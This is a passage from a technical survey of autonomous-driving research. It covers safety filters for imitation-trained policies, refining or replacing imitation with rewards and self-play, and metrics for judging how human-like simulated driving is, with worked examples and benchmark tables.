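The saved manoeuvre makes the guarantee possible. If the car has a safe action at the start, it will have one at every later step, so it will not collide during the run. This assumes that the software has the correct positions of the other vehicles, that the car moves as the model predicts, and that other drivers stay within the assumed limits.

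The guarantee also excludes collisions from behind. Geiger and Straehle removed vehicles from the simulation once they were behind the ego vehicle, reasoning that the ego vehicle would not be to blame if they hit it. On a real road, a layer that often brakes hard could cause rear-end collisions that this test would miss. The test also left out scenes that were unsafe from the start.

The researchers tested the method in log replay on about 1,500 trajectories from highD, a dataset of motorway traffic filmed by drones. The table gives results for policies that output a single bell curve over actions.

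| Method | Average distance from the human over 4 s | Distance after 4 s | Runs with a crash or road departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.47 m | 1.32 m | 13% |
| RAIL | 0.48 m | 1.35 m | 22% |
| FAGIL, layer used in training and driving | 0.59 m | 1.70 m | 0% |
| The same layer, used only in driving | 0.60 m | 1.78 m | 0% |

FAGIL eliminated crashes, but after four seconds its cars were 29% further from the human's position than GAIL's. Some loss of human-likeness is hard to avoid when a safety layer is designed for the worst case. Motorway drivers routinely follow at distances that would be too short if the car ahead braked as hard as it could, because they don't expect it to.

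RAIL crashed more often than GAIL in this test, despite its penalties. With a more flexible policy, each method crashed or left the road in 11% of runs. Geiger and Straehle suggest that the small dataset may explain RAIL's poor result.

The grid is practical only when an action consists of a few numbers. A grid over two accelerations is manageable, but a diffusion planner's eight-second trajectory contains 80 positions and headings, and a grid over all of them would have far too many boxes to test.

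### Training with the layer or adding it afterwards

The layer prevented crashes on highD whether or not it was present during training. Adding it after training is easier because the developer can train the policy as usual. But the layer then changes the policy's actions and leads the car into situations that never came up in training, which is another form of covariate shift.

Geiger and Straehle illustrate this with a policy that normally keeps a constant distance from the car ahead. It occasionally drifts too close and has learned to recover, but the recovery passes through a state that the safety layer forbids. With the layer on, the only remaining action takes the car onto the hard shoulder. The policy never drove there in training, so it hasn't learned how to return. The car stays on the shoulder, where it is safe but no longer drives like the demonstrators.

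They prove that the worst-case imitation error grows with the square of the run's length if the safety layer is used only during driving, but in proportion to the length if the policy also trains with the layer. The proof assumes that the human demonstrator always acts safely and that the numbers of states and actions are finite. On highD, training with the layer reduced the final error only from 1.78 to 1.70 metres, but the runs lasted just four seconds, which leaves little time for errors to build up.

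In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) also use a filter during training, but their connected cars learn by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They note that a filter alone does not change the policy, which keeps proposing unsafe actions. With the filter active during training, the cars could practise on unfamiliar maps without colliding. The method requires all vehicles to cooperate and broadcast their positions and routes, which human drivers do not do.

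Cao and Borrelli (2026) explain in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* that a policy trained with a safety filter usually still needs the filter after training. The safety guarantee applies to the filtered action, and the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions because the filter always corrects them.

Their alternative uses the filter only in training. Each ordinary imitation update alternates with several updates that pull the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. The finished network drives without the filter. In simulated racing, the share of runs that broke a safety constraint fell from 15% to 1%, with the same lap time as unconstrained imitation. The method needs more computing power during training and does not guarantee safety on the track. It also needs a filter that can calculate the nearest safe action, which is easier for a lone racing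 car than for a car in traffic.

### Filters for a finished policy

A *run-time filter* checks the output of a trained policy and should change it when, and only when, the policy would otherwise crash. Such a filter suits developers who cannot retrain a policy or do not want to risk damaging its existing abilities.

*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) describes a system that adds two networks to the original driving policy. One estimates whether the original policy would stay safe if it kept driving uncorrected. The other estimates whether a correction could bring the car back to a state that the original policy can handle. If the first estimate falls below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1, the system starts adjusting the planned trajectory. It stops once the first estimate rises above 0.9.

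The researchers tested it on 1,708 nuPlan scenes. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them.

| | Originally safe scenes (1,464) | Originally unsafe scenes (244) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with an intervention | 5.81% | 82.79% |
| Share of driving time with the filter active | 1.19% | 39.36% |
| Safe with the filter | 99.1% | 48.0% |

The filter repaired 117 unsafe scenes but made 13 safe ones unsafe, so the number of unsafe scenes fell from 244 to 140, or by 43%. The filter rarely intervened unnecessarily, but it was risky when it did. It acted in about 85 of the originally safe scenes, and the 13 new failures presumably came from these.

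In the originally safe scenes, the overall driving score and the scores for comfort and efficiency changed by less than 0.5 points out of 100. The filter was hardly active there, so these scores do not show how comfortable the ride was in the unsafe scenes.

One example suggests that a repaired scene can still be alarming. As the ego vehicle slowed for a red light, another vehicle began to pull out from the side. The filter made the ego vehicle speed up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s, and it passed the other vehicle with 53 centimetres to spare. The other vehicle was following its recorded path, so it could not respond to the sudden acceleration.

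Guan and Li prove that their method keeps the car safe whenever recovery is possible, but the proof assumes exact knowledge of which states are recoverable, while the working system relies on the two networks' estimates. In the 127 scenes that remained unsafe, either recovery was impossible or the system failed to achieve it, and the results do not distinguish between these cases.

For comparison, the researchers retrained the whole policy by reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenes. The retrained policy repaired 45.5% of the unsafe test scenes, almost as many as the filter, but stayed safe in only 59.5% of the originally safe ones. Including ordinary scenes in the retraining might have preserved more of its abilities.

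Another common type of filter uses a *control barrier function*, which limits how quickly a safety margin may shrink. For example, a rule might let the margin to the car ahead shrink by at most half its current size per second. The ego vehicle could then close in at up to 5 m/s when the margin is 10 metres, but only 2 m/s when it is 4 metres.

Such a rule can become impossible to follow. A car that is already closing in at 15 m/s with 10 metres to spare cannot slow to 5 m/s within a tenth of a second, however hard it brakes. For connected cars, Xu and colleagues prevent this by checking the margin along a complete braking manoeuvre, until every vehicle has stopped, so the filter never accepts an action that leaves too little room to stop.

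*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) builds a barrier-function filter into Diffusion Planner. The filter corrects the estimated trajectory at every denoising step, and the planner continues from the corrected version. It adjusts speed but not the planned path. In one of the paper's examples, a competing filter that could also steer avoided a collision by swerving into the oncoming lane.

Diffusion Planner collided in 68 scenes of a standard nuPlan test. With the filter, it collided in 10.29% of those scenes. Applying the filter only once, to the finished trajectory, gave a collision rate of 16.91%, and guiding the samples away from other vehicles gave 74.29%. On the full test, the filter raised the combined driving score from 0.83 to 0.88 out of 1, so it did not sacrifice overall progress or comfort for safety.

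The main drawback was slower planning, which took five times as long and produced only two plans a second. At that rate, a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres between plans. Filtering only the finished trajectory took 1.5 times as long as unfiltered planning. Ku and Lyu's proof that a safe speed always exists also depends on the car being able to stop instantly, which no real car can do.

A filter can slow the car without making it measurably safer. In 2026, *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* added a clearance check to the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. The nuPlan score fell from 0.9437 to 0.9403, mainly because the car made less progress, while the collision and comfort scores stayed the same.

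Explicit rules make interventions easier to explain. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added five rules to TransFuser v6, an imitation-trained policy. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Several calculate √(2ad), the highest speed from which the car could stop within the available distance d at braking rate a. At 5 m/s², that speed is 14.1 m/s with 20 metres available and 10 m/s with 10 metres. If the policy's command breaks a rule, the guard substitutes the nearest command that satisfies all five, and engineers can see which rule caused the change.

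The guard raised the success rate by 15% and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53%, without lowering the benchmark's driving score. However, the guard gets much of its information about the scene from the policy's own network. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian rule may not apply. The researchers partly address this by using radar to detect solid objects that the network does not recognise.

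All these filters depend on assumptions about what the car can sense and how other road users will move. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) points out that a filter keeps intervening outside the conditions it was designed for, even though its guarantee no longer applies. It proposes making the filter more cautious when a separate monitor rates confidence in the policy as low. This could reduce unnecessary interventions in familiar traffic, but only if the monitor detects unfamiliar situations in time.

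## Refining or replacing imitation with rewards

A safety layer stops a policy from carrying out some dangerous actions, but the policy may keep proposing them. Developers can instead change the policy by training it further with rewards for driving well, which has become a common second stage after imitation. More radically, some developers skip imitation and train the policy from rewards alone. In 2026, several policies trained without human trajectories outscored imitation-trained ones on major benchmarks.

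### Imitate first, then refine

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, survey this second stage, which they call *post-training*. The training signal usually comes from one of three sources:

- *Preference pairs* contain two trajectories for the same scene and a label for the better one. The label may come from a rule-based safety score, a vision-language model or the moment when a safety driver took over.
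- *Reinforcement learning* gives each rollout a reward for qualities such as avoiding collisions and making progress.
- *A teacher policy* labels the states that the student policy reaches, taking the place of the expert in DAgger.

Most of these methods also penalise the policy for moving away from the imitating policy it started as. With reinforcement learning, training maximises

average reward − λ × KL(π, π₀)

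Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the imitating policy. The KL divergence measures how much their action probabilities differ, and is zero if they are identical. For a single decision, the best policy under this objective chooses action a with a probability proportional to

π₀(a) × e^(R(a)/λ)

where R(a) is the reward for that action. Suppose the imitating policy enters a tight gap at a roundabout 20% of the time and otherwise waits. A sound reward might make entering worth 1 less than waiting, because of the collision risk. A faulty one might make it worth 1 more, because the car arrives sooner.

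| Penalty weight λ | Enters the gap, sound reward | Enters the gap, faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 22% |
| 1 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 97% |

A heavy penalty for departing from human driving keeps the policy close to it, including the risky parts. Reducing the penalty allows the reward to remove the risky behavior, but also allows a faulty reward to pull the policy just as far from human driving.

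Some researchers calculate the divergence in the opposite direction, which mainly penalises the policy for giving up actions that the imitating policy often takes. With the sound reward and λ at 0.2, the policy would then still enter the gap 3% of the time. This direction preserves more human behaviour but makes bad habits harder to remove.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) builds the comparison with π₀ into its loss. For a preferred trajectory w and a rejected trajectory l, the loss is

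−log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, π and π₀ are identical and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1, but only to 0.63 when β is 0.1. A smaller β therefore leaves more pressure on the policy to keep moving away from π₀.

The choice of preference pairs matters as much as the formula. Yang and colleagues describe DriveDPO, which combines similarity to human driving with a rule-based safety score, so that training can reject a trajectory that looks human but is unsafe. They warn that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a lane change is natural or a car yields at the right moment.

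### Waymo's test on difficult scenes

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) was an early large test of combining imitation with rewards. It used more than 100,000 miles of Waymo driving in San Francisco, split into 6.4 million ten-second training segments. The method optimises both goals at once instead of in two stages, by maximising the expected reward plus λ times the log probability of the human's recorded actions. A larger λ means more imitation. Because the imitation term covers only recorded situations, the reward has most influence in situations missing from the logs.

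The reward covers only collisions and road departures. The policy starts losing points within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, so it loses 0.6 points per step when passing a car 40 centimetres away. The researchers relied on the demonstrations to teach everything else.

A classifier ranked the scenes by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to have a collision or near miss in them. The table gives log-replay results for policies trained on the hardest tenth. A failure is a collision or a road departure, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

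| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Reward and cloning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined method failed less than half as often as cloning and 38% less often than adversarial imitation. Across all scenes, however, adversarial imitation failed slightly less often than the combined method.

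The combined policy also covered less distance, which gives a car fewer chances to crash. The shorter distance can't explain the whole improvement, because the reward-only policy travelled even less and failed more often. In a smaller experiment, adding a modest reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little effect on safety.

Training on reward alone also made the driving less human-like, with more swerving and abrupt acceleration. In one scene, the reward-only policy slowed down in a junction and another car hit it from behind.

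Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of the adversarial one by cause. The combined policy clipped other objects 8 times, compared with 16 for the adversarial policy, and left the road 2 times, compared with 8. But it crashed 7 times after entering the wrong lane or merging badly, while none of the adversarial policy's 40 failures had that cause. The reward had no term for lanes. Replayed vehicles hit the ego vehicle in 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of the adversarial policy's, so log replay probably makes the combined policy look more dangerous than it is.

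### From Boston to Singapore

In a stronger result, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a policy to imitate Boston driving and tested it in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The policy reached its destination in 42% of runs. After refinement, it did so in over 90%, and its score on Waymo's realism measure rose from 0.679 to about 0.765.

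The refinement used Singapore's lane maps, speed limits and typical traffic density, but no recordings of how people drive there. The policy learned through *self-play*, in which copies of it drive among one another in simulation, so the surrounding traffic improves as the policy does. A simple program generated the starting positions and destinations.

The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −0.75 for a collision or leaving the road. On its own, this reward can encourage recklessness. If waiting means running out of time and getting no reward, a manoeuvre with equal chances of arriving and crashing scores better than waiting, because its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125. Wang and colleagues penalised departures from the Boston policy partly to limit *reward hacking*, which Knox and colleagues describe.

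Refinement could improve both task success and human-likeness because the Boston policy was poor at both in Singapore. Among the refined versions, the researchers still found a trade-off between success and realism. They defined success only as reaching the destination in time, so the rise from 42% to over 90% does not show how much safer the policy became. The method also depends on human driving, since it starts from a policy trained on Boston drivers.

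### Self-play with and without human data

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how little human driving data is enough. They trained policies for 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

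One policy learned from this reward alone. For another, the researchers first cloned a policy from 30 minutes of expert driving (200 nine-second recordings). They then used this clone as an *anchor*, penalising the self-play policy for moving away from it, with λ set to 0.075. Unlike Waymo's imitation term, this penalty applies in the states the self-play policy itself reaches.

They compared both policies with a CAT-K fine-tuned version of SMART, the token model described earlier. SMART's training data covered about 52 days of driving. The table gives results for 10,000 scenes in log replay, except for the realism scores, which come from a separate evaluation. In a clean run, the car reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

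| Policy | Human driving used | Realism | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 0.680 | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| SMART with CAT-K | 52 days | 0.755 | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

SMART was the most human-like of the three but collided most often. It also completed far fewer runs, although this comparison favours the self-play policies, which receive the destination as an input and are rewarded for reaching it, whereas SMART learned to reproduce recorded motion.

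Using 30 minutes of human driving data cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the policy left the road more often, so the share of clean runs barely changed. Using more data did not make the policy more realistic.

Human data also made the remaining collisions less severe. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% without an anchor to 2.0% with one. Self-play alone produced very fast driving because training discounts later rewards, so arriving early brings a larger reward. Its runs averaged 3.8 seconds, versus 6.4 seconds with an anchor.

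The 30 minutes do not include the 50,000 recorded scenes that supplied maps, starting positions and destinations. When Cornelisse and colleagues used only ten scenes, the anchored policy's at-fault collision rate was 14%. In *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) had found that training on fewer scenario variations led to more unsafe driving on simulated highways.

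The advantage over imitation also largely disappeared in 200 scenes with many crossing paths. At-fault collision rates there were 2.1% to 2.8% for the better of the anchored policies and 2.7% for SMART, although Cornelisse and colleagues write that their policies kept their lead. The anchor still helped, since the comparable policy without human data had a rate of 4.9%.

### Training without human trajectories

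*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, describes a driving system trained without copying human trajectories. A teacher policy called DriveRL first learns by reinforcement learning, using exact information about the map, traffic lights and other road users. A planner that receives only camera images then learns from the teacher's trajectories. Human driving logs supply the starting scenes and destinations, but not the actions. Training the teacher took about 21 hours on 96 GPUs.

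The teacher loses 1 point for a collision and about 2 for leaving the road, and gains 0.5 for reaching its goal. At each of the 110 steps in a run, it can also earn up to 1/110 of a point for driving quality. The fraction it earns is the product of six scores, for crossing lanes, staying centred, keeping clear of the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Six scores of 0.9 multiply to only 0.53, and a zero on any of them reduces the driving-quality reward for that step to zero.

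This reward passes the parked-car test of Knox and colleagues. Ignoring discounting, a car parked safely in its lane would earn up to 1 point, while one that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway through the run would score −0.5. But the reward still encourages far more risk than a human driver would accept, because driving to the goal has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as the chance of such a crash is below 25% per 22-second run.

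The teacher averaged 93.57 on nuPlan across three sets of scenes, each tested in log replay and with reactive agents. It used a search that simulates up to 64 possible actions for five steps before choosing one. Without the search, it averaged 93.01.

| Scenes | Human, log replay | Teacher, log replay | Human, reactive | Teacher, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.53 | 95.54 | 80.32 | 94.53 |
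| Hard | 85.96 | 91.13 | 68.80 | 89.15 |
| Random | 94.03 | 95.93 | 75.86 | 95.12 |

Two other 2026 systems transfer what a policy learns in simulation to a camera-based planner. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), a camera-based student policy controls every car in a simulator that draws road users as plain boxes. A teacher trained by self-play labels the states the student reaches. The researchers then adapt only the student's image processing to real photographs.

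Rowe and colleagues tested the resulting planners on HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from photorealistic reconstructions of real scenes. A planner that predicts a single trajectory scored 33.2 out of 100 after self-play, compared with 20.7 when trained on human trajectories. The difference was much smaller for a planner that chooses among several trajectories, which scored 38.5 after self-play and 38.1 when trained on human trajectories with added simulated scenes. In the most extreme scenes, the version trained on human trajectories did better. Performance kept improving with more self-play.

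*TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained its teacher using only lane maps, without even logged starting positions and destinations. The teacher covered more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres in 96 hours on 16 graphics processors. The resulting camera-based planner scored 59.4 on NAVSIM's hard test, compared with 57.1 for DriveZero's best planner and 54.6 for the best human-trained planner in the Xiaomi comparison. The planner still needed real recordings to learn to interpret camera images, but it didn't need the human driver's actions.

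Xiong and colleagues also argue that self-play is a more efficient source of collision data. They calculate that, at American crash rates, a fleet has to drive about 16,000 hours to record one collision, while self-play generates collisions, near misses and recoveries as part of training.

### What it means to outscore a human

Log replay gives the fairer comparison because the recorded human path can't respond to reactive agents. The Xiaomi teacher's average lead is only 3.0 points in log replay, compared with 17.9 among reactive agents. Even the smaller lead depends on how the scoring formula combines progress, comfort and safety.

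The NAVSIM results show the effect of such a formula. The human scored 94.8 overall, with perfect scores for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. Almost all the lost points came from progress, where the human scored 87.5. The Xiaomi teacher scored slightly lower on each safety measure, including 99.8 for avoiding collisions, but it covered more ground in four seconds. That gave it 91.5 for progress and a higher overall score than the human, at 95.8.

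The Xiaomi researchers show scenes in which the road looks clear and their planner drives on, but the human driver hesitates. The human may have been inattentive or may have noticed something that the recording doesn't show, and the score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

A policy can score higher on nuPlan while running more red lights, because nuPlan does not penalise this. In a separate experiment, the Xiaomi researchers added a reward for obeying red lights. Violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but the policy's score fell in all six nuPlan tests, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. The teacher that averaged 93.57 had no red-light term in its reward.

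### The case for keeping human demonstrations

Good benchmark scores show that a policy can learn to handle difficult traffic without imitating people. They are weaker evidence that people can drive safely around the policy, because human drivers rely on conventions that a reward may omit. In self-play, almost any convention works if every copy of the policy follows it. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

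Their experiment supports this concern. When the policy was trained without human data, its at-fault collision rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher among recorded human traffic than among copies of itself. Adding an anchor reduced the difference to about 0.2 points. The bad merges and wrong-lane crashes in Waymo's combined policy also support the concern.

With pure self-play, designers can still write driving conventions into the reward. Xiong and colleagues include terms for lane position and traffic rules, and vary the weights so that one policy learns a range of driving styles. Their teacher scored 0.632 on the 2023 edition of Waymo's realism benchmark, a score they describe as level with the strongest learned traffic models. This suggests that a detailed reward can produce fairly human-like driving. However, the score may not be comparable with the realism scores above, because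 the benchmark has changed between editions.

Writing such a reward takes work, and the designer has to notice what it leaves out. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, GigaFlow, an earlier self-play system, needed nine individually tuned reward terms. Thirty minutes of demonstrations may supply some of the same information more easily, but they also carry over the recorded drivers' habits.

A policy can also overfit to its simulator. The Xiaomi teacher practised among replayed cars and cars following the Intelligent Driver Model, the same two kinds of traffic used in the nuPlan tests. A self-play version scored almost the same (93.11 against 93.01). Xiaomi still chose self-play for its real vehicles because it exposes the policy to more natural interactions, and suggests that the benefit cannot be seen in nuPlan's traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained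 policies directly against replayed traffic. The at-fault collision rate was 0.2% to 0.3% in replay, but 0.8% to 1.2% when every car ran the policy.

In DriveZero's experiments on NAVSIM, a camera-based planner scored 93.92 when it learned from human trajectories and 93.61 when it learned from the teacher's. The score rose to 94.41 only when the researchers also had the teacher drive to alternative destinations. The teacher's trajectories for the recorded routes were no better for training than the human ones, and its main advantage was that it could supply trajectories for routes the human had not taken.

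Neither side has much evidence from real roads. Cornelisse and colleagues tested their policies only in simulation and say it is an open question how well the results transfer. Xiaomi has run a self-play version of its teacher on a small fleet and shown it driving on a crowded city road, but the report gives no collision or human intervention rates.

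## Measuring how human-like the driving is

A policy can reach its destination without collisions and still drive in ways that surprise other road users, so developers have to measure human-likeness separately from success. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* defines a human-like policy as one that blends in, meaning that its behaviour is statistically consistent with that of human drivers. The assumption is that such a policy will transfer more reliably to roads it shares with people.

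### Distance from one recorded path

The simplest measures compare the policy's path with the path that a human drove from the same starting point. Let pₜ be the policy's position at step t, hₜ the human's position, and T the number of steps. Then

average displacement error (ADE) = (1/T) × the sum of |pₜ − hₜ| over all steps

final displacement error (FDE) = |p_T − h_T|

Both measures are in metres and take almost no time to calculate. Their weakness is that they compare the driving with that of the one human who drove the scene, and another sensible person might have driven differently.

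Suppose the recorded driver stays behind a slow lorry for eight seconds, while the policy changes lanes to overtake. It starts to move across after two seconds and is in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, after five. Ignoring any difference in forward motion, its FDE is 3.5 metres and its ADE is about 2 metres. Another policy stays in the lane but drives a metre closer to the lorry than the human did. Both of its errors are 1 metre, so tailgating gets a better score than normal overtaking.

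*Root-weighted square error* (RWSE) is a version for policies that sample their actions. The tester runs the policy n times from each of m recorded scenes and compares a quantity such as speed or sideways position at a chosen moment:

RWSE = √[(1/mn) × the sum of (simulated value − recorded value)² over all runs]

RWSE penalises variety even when human drivers vary in the same way, so the averaging problem that affects training also affects testing. If half of all drivers overtake the lorry and half stay behind it, a policy that chooses at random in the same proportions will differ from the recording half the time. Its RWSE for sideways position is √(½ × 3.5²), or about 2.5 metres. A policy that always straddles the lane marking has a lower RWSE of 1.75 metres, because it is 1.75 metres from every driver.

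Many researchers instead report the *minimum* ADE, which counts only the rollout closest to the recording. This no longer penalises a policy for sometimes overtaking, but it gives a perfect score to a policy that matches the recording in one rollout and crashes in the other 31.

A model can do well on these errors but less well on a broader measure of realism, as a 2023 Waymo competition for simulated traffic showed. The entry with the lowest minimum ADE, 1.08 metres, scored only 0.392 for realism. The winner, described in *Multiverse Transformer* (Wang, Zhao and Yi, 2023), scored 0.517 with a minimum ADE of 1.68 metres. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) found in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that entries with a lower minimum ADE tended to score higher for realism, but those with a lower ordinary ADE did not.

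Displacement is also a poor measure of how smooth the ride is. It is most useful over the first second or two, when human drivers' paths have had little time to diverge, and for checking whether a policy has changed unexpectedly between versions.

### Comparing distributions

A tester can check whether the policy does things as often as people do, rather than whether it does the same thing at the same moment. The tester collects every acceleration from the human recordings and from the policy's rollouts, then compares the two distributions. The same method works for speed, jerk, *headway* (the time a car needs to reach the current position of the car ahead) and *time to collision* (the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion).

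The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence sorts the values into bins. If hᵢ is the share of human values in bin i and pᵢ is the policy's share, then

KL(human, policy) = the sum of hᵢ × ln(hᵢ/pᵢ) over all bins

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

Consider just two bins, for hard braking and everything else. Humans brake hard in 2% of steps and the policy in 10%. The divergence is

0.02 × ln(0.02/0.10) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.90) = −0.032 + 0.083 = 0.051 nats

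Swapping the human and policy distributions gives a different value, 0.084 nats, so a reported KL divergence means little unless the researchers state its direction. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the same in both directions. To compute it, researchers average the two distributions, calculate the KL divergence of each one from that average, and then average the two results. It always lies between 0 and 0.69 nats.

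The table compares this policy with one that never brakes hard.

| Policy's rate of hard braking | KL(human, policy) | KL(policy, human) | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of steps | 0.051 | 0.084 | 0.015 |
| Never | Infinite | 0.020 | 0.007 |

KL(human, policy) is infinite in the bottom row because the policy never brakes hard and humans sometimes do. Testers usually avoid this by adding a small amount to every bin, but the result then depends on the amount they add. By the other two measures, a policy that never brakes hard is closer to human driving than one that brakes hard too often. The policy that never brakes hard might be an unusually smooth driver, or it might be unable to make an emergency stop.

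Rarer events have even less effect on the divergence. If a policy had ten collision steps in every 100,000 and humans had one, the divergence from human to policy would be about 0.00007 nats. This is less than a seven-hundredth of the divergence due to the difference in hard braking, even though the policy would have ten times as many collision steps as humans. Divergences describe ordinary driving well, but they cannot show that a policy is safe.

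Pooling data from many drivers can hide unusual ones. Suppose each of 100 human drivers brakes hard in 2% of steps, while in simulation 90 cars never brake hard and ten do so in 20% of steps. Both pooled rates are 2%, so the divergence is zero, even though no simulated car has the same rate as any of the humans. Comparing the spread of rates across individual drivers would reveal the difference.

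Comparing one feature at a time can also hide dangerous combinations. A speed of 108 km/h is normal on a motorway and a ten-metre gap is normal in a queue, so a policy could match the human distributions of speed and gap while sometimes driving at 108 km/h ten metres behind another vehicle, which few people do. Comparing headway would reveal this combination because headway depends on both speed and gap. Single-feature comparisons can also ignore the order of events, so they could miss the highway policy's alternating left and right turns.

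Researchers disagree about which features to compare. Montali and colleagues report that earlier simulators were judged on path curvature, speed, jerk or the distance between vehicles. In their own experiments, comparing features such as speed and jerk across a whole dataset was not very sensitive. In the roundabout study, however, a divergence between accelerations revealed SHAIL's jerkiness, which position errors did not show.

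The choice of bins also affects the result. Wide bins can group gentle braking with emergency braking, while narrow ones may contain so few values that the divergence mostly reflects chance. Splitting the human drivers into two random groups and calculating the divergence between them provides a useful comparison. If the policy's divergence from one group is no larger than the divergence between the two groups, the test can't distinguish the policy from a human.

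### Counting what emerges over a drive

Some behaviour, such as a lane change, results from dozens of small steering decisions. A policy can predict each decision fairly well yet change lanes far too often, so testers count such events over complete runs. Kuefler and colleagues did this for lane changes and hard braking on the highway.

These counts need a lot of driving. If people change lanes once every two minutes, 1,000 runs of ten seconds will contain about 83 lane changes. That number could easily vary by 18 in either direction by chance, so the test could miss a policy that changes lanes 20% more often than people do.

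Evaluators also choose which vehicles to include. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) measures the rate of abnormal events among all moving road users, because Waymo's realism score covers only a selected subset. It excludes stationary vehicles because a parked car is easy to imitate and would make the average look better.

### Waymo's realism score, step by step

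The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge combines several distributions into one score. Waymo designed it to test simulated traffic, but researchers also use it to judge policies for the ego vehicle. The difficulty is that each recorded scene has only one outcome, so there is no human distribution for that scene. The scorer instead builds a distribution from the model's rollouts and checks how much probability it gives to what the human did:

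1. The model receives about one second of recorded motion and a map. It simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, moving every road user, up to 128 of them, ten times a second.
2. The scorer calculates features of each road user's behaviour, such as its speed and whether it collided.
3. For each feature, it sorts the simulated values into a histogram. Speed produces 2,560 values for each road user (32 rollouts of 80 steps), and they all go into the same histogram regardless of when they occurred. Collision produces only 32 values, a yes or no for each rollout.
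4. It finds the share of simulated values in the same bin as the recorded value. This share is the *likelihood*. For a feature such as speed, which has a recorded value at each step, it takes the geometric mean of the likelihoods. Two steps with likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.1 would give 0.2.
5. It averages the results over road users and scenes, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds them up.

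Suppose the recorded driver did not collide, and 24 of the 32 rollouts have no collision. The collision likelihood is 24/32, or 0.75. The original scorer adds 0.1 to each bin's count so that no likelihood is zero, which changes the result to 24.1/32.2, or 0.748. Collision has a weight of 0.25, so the eight rollouts with collisions lower the model's total score by about 0.06.

The table shows the 2025 weights and the results for SMART-R1, a token model that ranked first on the leaderboard. Both come from *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025).

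| Group | Features and weights | Total weight | SMART-R1's score | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning rate and turning acceleration (0.05 each) | 0.20 | 0.494 | 0.099 |
| Interaction | Collision (0.25), distance to nearest road user (0.10), time to collision (0.10) | 0.45 | 0.811 | 0.365 |
| Map | Leaving the road (0.25), distance to road edge (0.05), running a red light (0.05) | 0.35 | 0.920 | 0.322 |

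The total is 0.786. Even a perfect copy of the recording would get a motion score below 1, so the low motion score here is not necessarily poor. For example, if a driver spends half of the eight seconds at 10 m/s and half at 5 m/s, and all 32 rollouts copy this exactly, half of the simulated speeds fall in each bin and the speed likelihood is 0.5. A score therefore needs to be compared with the score of recorded driving on the same scenes.

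### The leaderboard and its changing formula

Waymo is not holding a formal competition in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges* page. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, July 2026) still ranks SMART-R1 first in a comparison table. The table combines the paper's own figures for recorded driving and constant velocity with the learned models' scores from the SMART-R1 study.

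| Simulated traffic | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 0.8330 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 |
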